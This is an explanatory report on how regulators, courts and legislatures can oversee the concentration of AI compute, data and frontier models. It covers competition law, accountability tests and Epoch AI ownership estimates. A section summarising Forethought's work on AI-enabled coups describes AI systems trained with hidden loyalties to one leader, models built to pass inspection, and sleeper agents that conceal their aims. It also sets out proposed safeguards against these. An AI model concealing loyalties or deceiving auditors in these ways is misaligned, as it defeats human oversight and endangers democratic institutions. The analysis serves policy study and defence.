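# How national institutions can oversee AI compute and model concentration within a country

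## The parts of AI production and the public bodies that oversee them

A few companies hold most of the important positions in the production chain behind models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Concentration means that a few companies, or a government, hold a large share of the chips, the data or the leading models. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Within a country, regulators, courts, legislatures and other public bodies are responsible for finding out who holds what, setting limits and correcting abuses. Most of these bodies are older than the technology, and they rely largely on powers that lawmakers wrote for other industries.

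### From chips to users

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure, data, models and applications (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026, *Global giants in the AI supply chain*). For oversight, it helps to split infrastructure into data centres and cloud services, because different public bodies oversee the buildings and the services sold from them.

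AI production starts with chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print circuits fine enough for these advanced chips. Few firms can enter because the research and factories cost billions of dollars before the first sale. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), puts the three companies' research spending at almost $20 billion in 2024.

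The chips go into data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The industry often measures a data centre's size in megawatts. Building one and connecting it to the grid can take years, which favours companies able to sign long contracts with power producers well before they need the power.

Cloud companies then rent the machines out. A cloud is called "public" because any customer may in principle buy from it, not because the state is involved, whereas a private cluster serves its owner. A large provider spreads its fixed costs over more customers, and egress fees (charges for moving data out) discourage those customers from leaving.

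Developers also need text, images, audio and video as data to train models. As freely available material runs short, companies with popular services gain an advantage because their users keep producing more data. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) give Facebook and LinkedIn as examples in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, but add that extra data may bring diminishing returns for some uses.

Training uses computation to adjust billions of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", until the model predicts its data well. More than 300 such models were on the market when Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote. A handful of firms made the leading ones, because developers must pay for training before they earn any revenue, and training costs the same however many customers use the model.

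The last part is distribution. People reach a model through a chatbot, through software from other companies that pay to use the model, or inside a product they already have, such as a search engine. Large companies benefit here from habit and default placement, since a company that owns a search page can offer its model there without persuading users to install anything.

Many of the same companies work in several layers of AI production. Frost and colleagues used the annual reports of large listed American AI companies to count how many of the five layers each one worked in. The average was about two in the early 2000s and has since risen to between three and four. Working in several layers can lower costs, and a large company from one layer may be the only firm rich enough to challenge the leader in the next, as Google does with its own chips. It also means many developers buy what they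 need most from a competitor.

### Units and names

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, so two clusters with the same rating can differ considerably in memory and networking.

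A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. H100-equivalents measure a company's computing capacity, while FLOP measure the work done. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent of peak perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can work out which training runs are possible, but not which ones took place.

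The hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle is included. Jackson and Hogg use the term only for the three biggest sellers of cloud services. Their definition excludes Meta, which has vast amounts of compute but had no cloud business in early 2026.

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable models in existence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented the great majority of the compute they use, so a register that listed only chip owners would miss two of the most important users.

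A model has open weights if its developer has published the trained parameters, so that others can run it on their own machines. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* (Brookings, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, which in early 2026 wrote code about as well as American models and cost far less to use. Nobody can cut off a user who already has a copy, but that user still needs chips to run it.

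### The public bodies

No single institution oversees the whole chain. The table lists the main ones, with the power that distinguishes each.

| Public body | Distinguishing power | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition authority | Challenges mergers and abuses of market power | US Federal Trade Commission; UK Competition and Markets Authority; China's State Administration for Market Regulation |
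| AI safety regulator or testing institute | Examines the models themselves | EU AI Office; UK AI Security Institute |
| Energy regulator | Sets the terms on which large users draw power from the grid | US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission; Ofgem in Britain |
| Financial regulator | Makes banks show that they could survive the failure of a key supplier | Bank of England; European Central Bank |
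| Data protection authority | Stops unlawful use of personal data, including in training | CNIL in France; Ireland's Data Protection Commission |
| Courts | Give binding rulings and annul unlawful decisions | US federal courts; Court of Justice of the EU |
| Legislature | Creates, funds and limits most of the other bodies | US Congress; UK Parliament |
| Public audit office | Inspects the government's own spending and contracts | US Government Accountability Office; UK National Audit Office |
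| Agency that runs public computers | Decides who gets time on machines that the state pays for | EuroHPC Joint Undertaking; US national laboratories |

Some bodies in the same row have different powers. For instance, an AI safety regulator can demand access to a model, while a testing institute may need the developer's consent.

This section includes the European Union, although it is not a country, because its rules bind companies inside its member states. The European Commission enforces competition law and the rules for general-purpose AI models, while national authorities apply the same competition law in their own countries. In September 2026, the Commission issued new guidelines on abuse of market power. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority pointed out in *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* that these bind only the Commission, though they may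 also guide national authorities and courts.

### Four tests of accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), repeats a history that traces the idea to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders in his realm to give a count of what they owned. Today, it is mostly the powerful who must account to those who check them. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

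Openness alone does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to examine what the actor discloses. For Bovens, the deciding condition is that the actor could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety report informs the public but does not answer to anyone for its contents.

Applied to those who hold compute, data or models, the definition yields four tests of a public body's power:

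1. Can it see what the holder has and does?
2. Can it demand reasons?
3. Can it impose a cost?
4. Can it reverse the result?

Bovens treats the last two together, since a veto is one of the consequences an actor may face. With compute there is good reason to separate them, because a rich company can pay a fine and keep the advantage it gained. One body does not have to pass all four tests by itself. An audit office can usually expose waste and recommend a remedy but cannot enforce it, so it relies on parliament to pressure the minister.

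### When a cloud company refuses chips to a rival

Suppose a cloud company owns a large share of the AI chips for rent in a country and also trains its own models. A rival developer asks to rent 10,000 chips for three months. The cloud company says none will be free for eighteen months.

A cloud company that turns a customer away may really have no capacity to spare. Jackson and Hogg cite the UK competition authority's finding that the supply of AI chips had fallen short of demand for three years, and in a shortage every cloud company turns some customers away. They also warn that in a shortage a supplier can serve its own projects and preferred partners first, and so decide who can compete. Using control of an input to shut out rivals is called foreclosure, and from the outside it looks the same as a real lack of capacity.

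An overseer can tell the two apart only with the company's allocation records, which show how many chips were free, who got them, when and at what price. The rival has only a refusal letter. An energy regulator could learn how many megawatts the site draws, but not who its customers are. A competition authority can demand the records once it opens an investigation, so it passes the first test, but only if somebody complains or it already has grounds for suspicion.

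Whether the company must give reasons depends on the law that applies. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids abuse of a dominant position, and a company without such a position is generally free to choose its customers. Under the Commission's new guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely but possible below a market share of 40 per cent, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). Three cloud companies with 30 per cent each could therefore all refuse to serve the rival. To act under Article 102, the Commission would probably have to prove that they were dominant together, through links between them or tacit coordination.

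If the company is dominant, the test for abuse depends on whom it developed the chips for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set a looser standard for an input that a company developed for others to use. Withholding such an input can be an abuse even if the rival could manage without it. Slow replies, unfair terms, and cutting off an existing customer who competes with the supplier and places ordinary orders can also be abuses. The standard is stricter for an input that the company developed solely for its own use. Refusing to supply it can be an abuse only if the rival cannot compete without it and has no real or potential substitute, and if the refusal is capable of eliminating all effective competition from that rival. Even a less advantageous substitute normally defeats the claim.

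The looser standard seems to apply to chips in a rental business, and the stricter one to a cluster that a company built only to train its own models. Many hyperscalers have both, sometimes with the same kind of chip in each. The company's lawyers would surely argue that the chips it refused to provide belong to the private cluster, and much of the case would depend on whether that argument succeeded.

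American law gives the rival less protection. Shishene Jing (2026), who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, sets out the doctrine in an article on Nvidia's chips. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a monopolist could be liable for breaking off business with a competitor if it gave up short-term profit to exclude that competitor. The court narrowed this in *Trinko* (2004), and a plaintiff now has to show that the monopolist sacrificed profit for no reason other than to harm competitors. That is very hard to prove when chips are scarce, because a cloud company loses nothing by refusing a rival if another customer will take the same chips at the same price. Brookings is similarly pessimistic about claims against a model developer that cuts off a company building on its model, as Anthropic did to the coding startup Windsurf in 2025 when OpenAI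 was about to buy it.

On the third test, a competition authority in the EU can fine a company that has abused its dominant position, but a court can overturn the fine on appeal. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over its rebates, and Intel won the dispute over them in 2024.

Reversal is the hardest of the four. An authority or a court can order the company to supply the rival, but chip designers release new models every one or two years, and by the time of the order the rival may have missed the training run it wanted the chips for, or gone out of business. Subspace, a technology firm that no longer operates, sued Amazon's cloud division for monopolisation in 2023. A judge dismissed the claims with leave to amend in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Rival Over Cloud-Computing Monopolization Claims* (2025). In April 2026 the two sides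 were still arguing over whether a third amended complaint could go ahead, as MLex reported in *Subspace says Amazon must face US antitrust claims over cloud computing* (2026).

An agency with public computers could help the rival much sooner by giving it time on one. That would not hold the cloud company to account in any of the four senses. It might even weaken the rival's case under the stricter European standard, because the cloud company could argue that the public computer is a substitute.

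## How the risks of concentration in a country differ from those in a company

When a cloud company refuses chips to a rival developer, the rival can complain to a regulator or sue, because the state has power over the company. If the government owns the chips, or depends on the company that does, the rival has to complain to a party with a stake in the outcome. This makes concentration in a country harder to correct, even where the number of chips is the same.

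### Checks on a company and checks on a government

| Check | In a company | In a country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority above the leader | Board, shareholders and the law of the state | A constitution, which the state's own courts and officials have to enforce |
| Leaving | Staff can resign and customers can switch | Citizens need another country that will take them |
| Force | The leader can dismiss staff, refuse service or sue | The leader has police, prisons and armed forces |
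| Interests of the overseer | A regulator normally owns no shares in the company and can do without its products | The government may be the company's customer, investor or dependant |

The middle column describes a company where the usual checks work. But a founder with most of the votes can overrule the other shareholders, and customers who have built their software around one cloud may find it nearly impossible to switch. Even then, the law applies to the company, and the police will ultimately enforce a court order. Nobody can send police against a national government. An EU member state answers to the Court of Justice, but the court relies on that state's own officials to carry out its judgments.

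Constitutions make up for this by setting parts of the state against one another. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose extending separated powers and federalism to AI, so that people, the state, enterprises and the most powerful AI systems check one another. They acknowledge that this requires a government structure that can distribute power. A one-party state has little division of power to extend to AI.

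Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them, and that company leaders have similarly relied on boards and senior executives. AI that does these people's work would make them dispensable. A chief executive who no longer needs any staff is still subject to the law, but there may be nothing left to restrain a head of state who no longer needs soldiers or civil servants.

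The difference in force between a government and a company already shows in their ordinary dealings. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled the models for every customer, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts. Customers abroad could switch to another developer, but Anthropic had no alternative to the US government.

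### Three forms of concentration

A country's compute and leading models may belong to a few private firms, to a state programme, or to firms and a government that depend on each other. Most countries where AI is built have some of each, but it helps to consider the three arrangements separately because each fails a different test of accountability first.

When a few private firms hold most of a country's AI compute and models, oversight fails first because the public body can't see what the firms hold and do. The state is still separate from the firms and can demand explanations, fine them or break them up once it knows enough, but it often doesn't, because the firms have the records and most of the expertise.

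This matters beyond prices and market shares. Marcin Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, makes the human-rights case. According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a firm exercises "private governance" when its contracts and technical decisions set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Terms of service, for example, can decide what research a university may do with a model, or whose account the firm suspends. The risk to rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

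- people need the service to take part in economic or social life;
- the provider is hard to replace;
- it makes its decisions out of sight;
- nobody can effectively review them.

Even in a market with three competing suppliers, all four conditions can hold for a hospital that has built its systems around one supplier. A competition authority could therefore find nothing wrong while the hospital's patients had no way to challenge a decision.

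The legal argument is weaker. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but not every business decision can be challenged under it. Users have to rely on data protection, labour and consumer law instead. Marciniak also stresses that concentration does not by itself violate any right. The evidence is a review of separate cases, which can show how harm comes about but not how common it is.

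In a state-held programme, the first test to fail is probably whether anyone can demand reasons. Parliament approves the budget, so it knows the programme exists and roughly how large it is, and a few members may have clearance to see more. But when members ask why officials used a model in a certain way, the officials can reply that the answer is secret, and courts tend to defer to governments on national security. Fines also do little, because they only move public money from one account to another.

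Some on the American left want public ownership anyway. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the case for taking more than a half share into public ownership is stronger than most people realise. Public ownership would answer the complaint that nobody elected the companies' owners, but it leaves open who would check the state once it owns them.

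Where firms and the state are closely tied, the government can usually inspect a firm and get explanations from it. Its ability to penalize the firm fails first, because a fine lowers the value of the state's own shares, and a suspension may interrupt a service that the army or the tax office uses every day.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would tie the government closely to the largest American AI companies. It would give the public half of these companies through a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The threshold for inclusion is $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reported. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block harmful decisions, and the public would share the profits. Schneier on Security's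 *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both aims but reaches a very different conclusion about how to achieve them.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Interest in government ownership crosses party lines. Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials had preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

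Judged by the four tests, a half share in the companies would considerably strengthen the government's control over them, but it would add no check on the government, which would now profit from their success.

### How AI could make a coup easier

The worst case in any of these forms is that someone uses AI to take over the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out. Mature democracies hardly ever have coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. They argue that AI could remove the need to win anyone over. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts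 in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, which is well beyond the systems of April 2025.

One danger is AI that developers have openly trained to obey a single leader. This can happen without anyone intending a coup. Suppose a country under threat rushes to replace soldiers with robots, and the president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

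Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. A chief executive who has replaced most researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to build the next generation so that it secretly serves the chief executive. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, until the army buys one of them. An inspection at that point may not reveal the loyalty, since the system could have been built to pass. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and hiding a loyalty in a leading model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but those colleagues would be gone if the research were automated.

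A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation could each reduce the number of developers. Within a developer, security rules may keep staff away from dangerous capabilities while executives or senior officials insist on access. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter much more if AI were speeding up AI research. When Forethought wrote, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

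These dangers reinforce one another. Somebody with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that auditors lack the tools to find, or to advise them on persuading an army to accept robots that obey one person. A group could also seize power by hacking military systems, which might share the same weakness if one developer's AI had designed most of them, or by building an army of drones in automated factories, where there would be no workers to raise the alarm. A head of state could gain power without military AI, by using AI to run better election campaigns, enforce the law selectively against opponents and replace officials who might refuse to cooperate, such as members of an electoral commission.

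The evidence for this argument is uneven. History supports the claim that coups need followers, and experiments support the claim that a model can hide its aims. The claim that one group could get far enough ahead in AI to exploit both facts against a state is a forecast, which Forethought supports mostly with reasoning and hypothetical scenarios.

### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends rules on how anyone may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and a wider spread of information and power. The main recommendations are listed below, each with the danger it addresses.

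| Danger | Rule | How to enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI systems follow the law, and no one person commands enough military AI for a coup | Orders pass through several officers or need several approvals, possibly with a judicial veto |
| Hidden loyalty | AI systems refuse to help insert one, and armed forces use AI from several independent developers | Independent auditors examine the model's internals, training data and code |
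| Exclusive access | Developers share planning and strategy tools widely, and dangerous tools with several trusted bodies | Developers report capabilities and use of compute to staff, officials and legislators from all major parties |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems get the strongest cyber tools before others do | Several people monitor how the defenders use them |
| Secret build-up of weapons | No private firm or small group of officials develops AI weapons unsupervised | Overseers judge a factory by what it could make, whatever its stated purpose |

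A developer's internal security has to protect against its most senior executives as well as outsiders. Forethought suggests that separate teams handle separate stages of development, and that the developer takes a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and stores copies in several safe places, so that later checks would reveal tampering. Autonomous weapons should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. Whistleblowers should also have protection in case the other measures fail.

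Developers control many of these measures themselves, and a rule that a company sets for itself does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. Forethought therefore wants governments to require the measures through procurement, regulation and legislation. That helps little if the danger comes from the government. The remaining protection is then the developer's contract with the government, which the government cannot change alone. The government can still put pressure on the developer, and Stead and Hobbs call the court dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

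Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but it expects the safeguards to reduce the risk anyway, partly because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Writing the rules is a harder problem, because "follow the law" gives an AI system no clear instruction in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about what the law is.

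### Concentration without a coup

Power could also gradually become concentrated in a few hands without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this could happen besides power grabs.

The first is economic. Governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, educated people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would lose that reason. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to become less accountable. A fund like the one Sanders proposes would give the US government a large income of this kind. A commenter on another of Hadshar's pieces, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, offers Norway as a counterexample, a rich democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. The commenter admits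 that Norway is a single case and that oil brings in far less than 95 per cent of its income.

A company with a monopoly on the best AI might also outgrow everyone else. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would reach half of world output in about seven years and 99 per cent in about fourteen. These growth rates are only illustrative, but at that pace the company would have to keep its monopoly through several elections and probably several antitrust cases.

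Hadshar calls the other process epistemic interference, meaning that most people lose the ability to understand what is going on and to act together. Firms and governments may keep their work secret, or events may move too fast for most people to follow. People may also rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, whether or not anyone intended that.

80,000 Hours gives a scenario in which these processes work together. The US government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives, and the leading company supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president wants to block that company's merger with a competitor, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the compute for American AI. The president gives up after the council's models predict economic collapse if the merger fails and citizens'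 own AI advisers defend the merger. Nobody violates the constitution, and the president has the legal power to stop the merger. The weakness of binding firms and the state together is that the president depends on the merging company for the facts.

Hadshar's *Sense-making* notes, which build on ideas of Nora Ammann, explain why such a slide could speed up. Societies limit power through formal checks such as law and elections, the distribution of money and military force, and access to information. Losing any one of these makes the others easier to erode. A court ruling against the council, for instance, would need officials willing to enforce it and a public that knew why it mattered.

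### Reasons to expect resistance

80,000 Hours counts it as one reason for hope that nearly everyone, including most of today's powerful people, would lose if power became this concentrated, and so might be expected to prevent it. This argument is most convincing for an open power grab, which people can recognise. People would have to agree that something was wrong before they could resist a gradual change, and if AI did most of the work, they would lose their usual means of pressure, because strikes achieve little when nobody needs the strikers' labour. Coups have also often succeeded by looking inevitable, which discourages people who would otherwise fight back. Fear of concentration can even make matters worse if each side tries to seize power before the others do.

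Another reason for doubt is that the lead among AI models changes hands often, and a company that leads for a few months has little time to turn its lead into political power. This is strong evidence against one company outgrowing the world, but weaker evidence against a coup. By April 2025 only three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Turnover among released models is also weak evidence about unreleased models and about how many people inside the leading company can use them. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is much higher with a single developer but still serious with several.

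The broadest objection comes from researchers who expect human institutions to slow AI down. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as normal technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, a new drug has to go through clinical trials however quickly AI finds it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on long, open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

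If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a sudden coup is much less likely. Taking over a state is an extremely open-ended task, and an army can replace its soldiers only as fast as it can buy, test and maintain robots. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would weaken the argument about exclusive access.

However, some of the slowness comes from the people a leader would want to replace. Clinical trials take years because regulators insist on them, and a president who orders AI into every ministry is trying to get rid of that sort of resistance. A war or other emergency could also shorten the delays. The objection therefore seems stronger against a takeover within months than against one over ten or fifteen years. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability that needs serious reform.

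### Whether a few developers are easier to oversee than many

Fewer developers are easier to oversee, since a regulator with fifty inspectors can assign ten to each of five developers but only one to each of fifty. Having few developers also limits the number of people who could misuse the most dangerous capabilities, and may ease the pressure to neglect safety to keep up with competitors. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours a single national project. A commission set up by the US Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

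In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson weigh the idea of a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. A single project would end most racing between Western companies. By pooling their compute, it might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. It would also have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would help defend them.

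Each of these gains is uncertain. China might respond by centralising its own development or trying harder to steal the model. A project that a government had presented to voters as a race against China would be politically hard to pause. A very large project also has more staff and buildings to protect. Governments could instead limit racing between several developers by regulating them. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine each other's systems for faults and have customers who may care about safety.

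Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, other people would get less access to advanced AI, and the project would grow closer to the government. The risk could be smaller if many companies were allowed to adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and if the law barred the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But officials can repeal such rules, whereas competing companies have to offer access to survive. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. If a government centralises anyway, Forethought's paper on coups recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries, and a public-private partnership rather than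 nationalisation.

A regulator can probably oversee a handful of developers more easily than either fifty or one. With several, it can compare their answers and hire experts who have worked for a competitor. It can also suspend one developer while the others keep supplying hospitals and ministries. Suspending the only developer would cut off everyone, so ministers would be unlikely to allow it.

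## Measuring who holds compute, data and models

The number of powerful AI companies a regulator finds in its country depends partly on what it counts. The regulator has to pick a layer, such as chips or models, and then decide whether to count what companies own, what they use or what is located in the country. Only then can it gather estimates, turn them into shares of a total and state how far off the shares might be. The arithmetic is simple, and most disagreement over how concentrated AI is comes from the earlier choices, including which total to use.

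Compute is the easiest layer to measure because chips are physical objects that are bought and sold. But most of the public figures come from one research institute, Epoch AI, which cannot compel anyone to share records. A regulator that could require companies to report their compute would replace many of Epoch AI's estimates with reported figures.

### Working out who owns the chips

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, but Nvidia does not publish a list of buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore estimates the number of chips sold from Nvidia's revenue and typical chip prices, then divides that number among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI relies on financial analysts for the split among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19 per cent of Nvidia's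 total revenue. Data centres bring in about 88 per cent of that total, and Microsoft presumably buys little else from Nvidia, so its share of data-centre revenue is about 21 per cent.

Epoch AI then checks these shares against what the buyers spend. Meta's capital spending grew so fast in 2025 that, if its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 per cent, chips would have made up a shrinking part of its budget. That seemed wrong during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to about 13 per cent. It also allows for bulk discounts. If large buyers account for a fraction *h* of sales and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. If they account for half of sales and get a 10 per cent discount, that is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 6 per cent more chips.

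Other owners' holdings are better documented. CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, reports its power capacity and sometimes its chip count to investors. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has nearly all its chips in two data centres around Memphis. Through 2025 Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them, so every TPU counts as Google's. Amazon's Trainium chips likewise count as Amazon's. The count attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group and omits Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, which Epoch AI considers few in number.

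Because many inputs are uncertain, the institute runs its model repeatedly with different plausible values and reports the middle result and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Such ranges cover only the uncertainties the modellers thought of. In March 2026, new figures from Amazon cut the estimated number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to the chip-sales edition of Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

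Epoch AI's *FAQ* uses "ownership" more loosely than a court would. It assigns some data centres to a single technology company even though outside investors own part of them, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. This is probably the right choice for oversight, since the company that runs the machines decides who can use them, but a court ordering a sale would need to identify the legal owner.

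Nobody has fully listed the owners of about a quarter of Nvidia's compute, and these owners make up most of the category "Other". Neoclouds, which are young companies like CoreWeave, may own most of this compute. There are dozens of them besides CoreWeave, which is estimated separately at about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Another part consists of projects promoted by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". These projects generated around 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of them, so a government that counted them all as public compute would overstate how much it controls. The rest belongs to ordinary businesses, research laboratories and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training.

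### What the ownership figures show

Epoch AI used this method to calculate that the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in late 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, but that figure excludes chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. The institute estimates the smuggled chips at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 per cent. The five American companies' share would not change, because the smuggled chips would be moved from the "Other" category.

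Epoch AI has also put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60 per cent. A correction probably explains most of the difference between "about two-thirds" and its figure of over 70 per cent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records on 15 April that the institute had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under Oracle and under "Other". Removing the duplicates cut the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The five companies had roughly 14.3 million, which is 68 per cent of the old total of 21 million and more than 71 per cent of the corrected total of 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), published on 10 April, gave the share as more than 60 per cent. The announcement it covered, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), now gives over 70, presumably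 because the institute updated it after the correction.

These shares are a year old, and the industry changes quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the new chips may not belong to Google, however, because Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs for itself.

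### Who uses the chips

An owner of compute can refuse a customer, but the user trains and runs the models. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers it believes use the most compute. The estimates are for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts |
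| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An estimated share of Meta's chips, plus some rented ones |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its data centres |

The estimate for DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69 per cent were running at the end of the year, since chips take weeks or months to install. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half. That is 46 per cent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 35 and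 57 per cent figures rest on indirect evidence such as Google's research spending.

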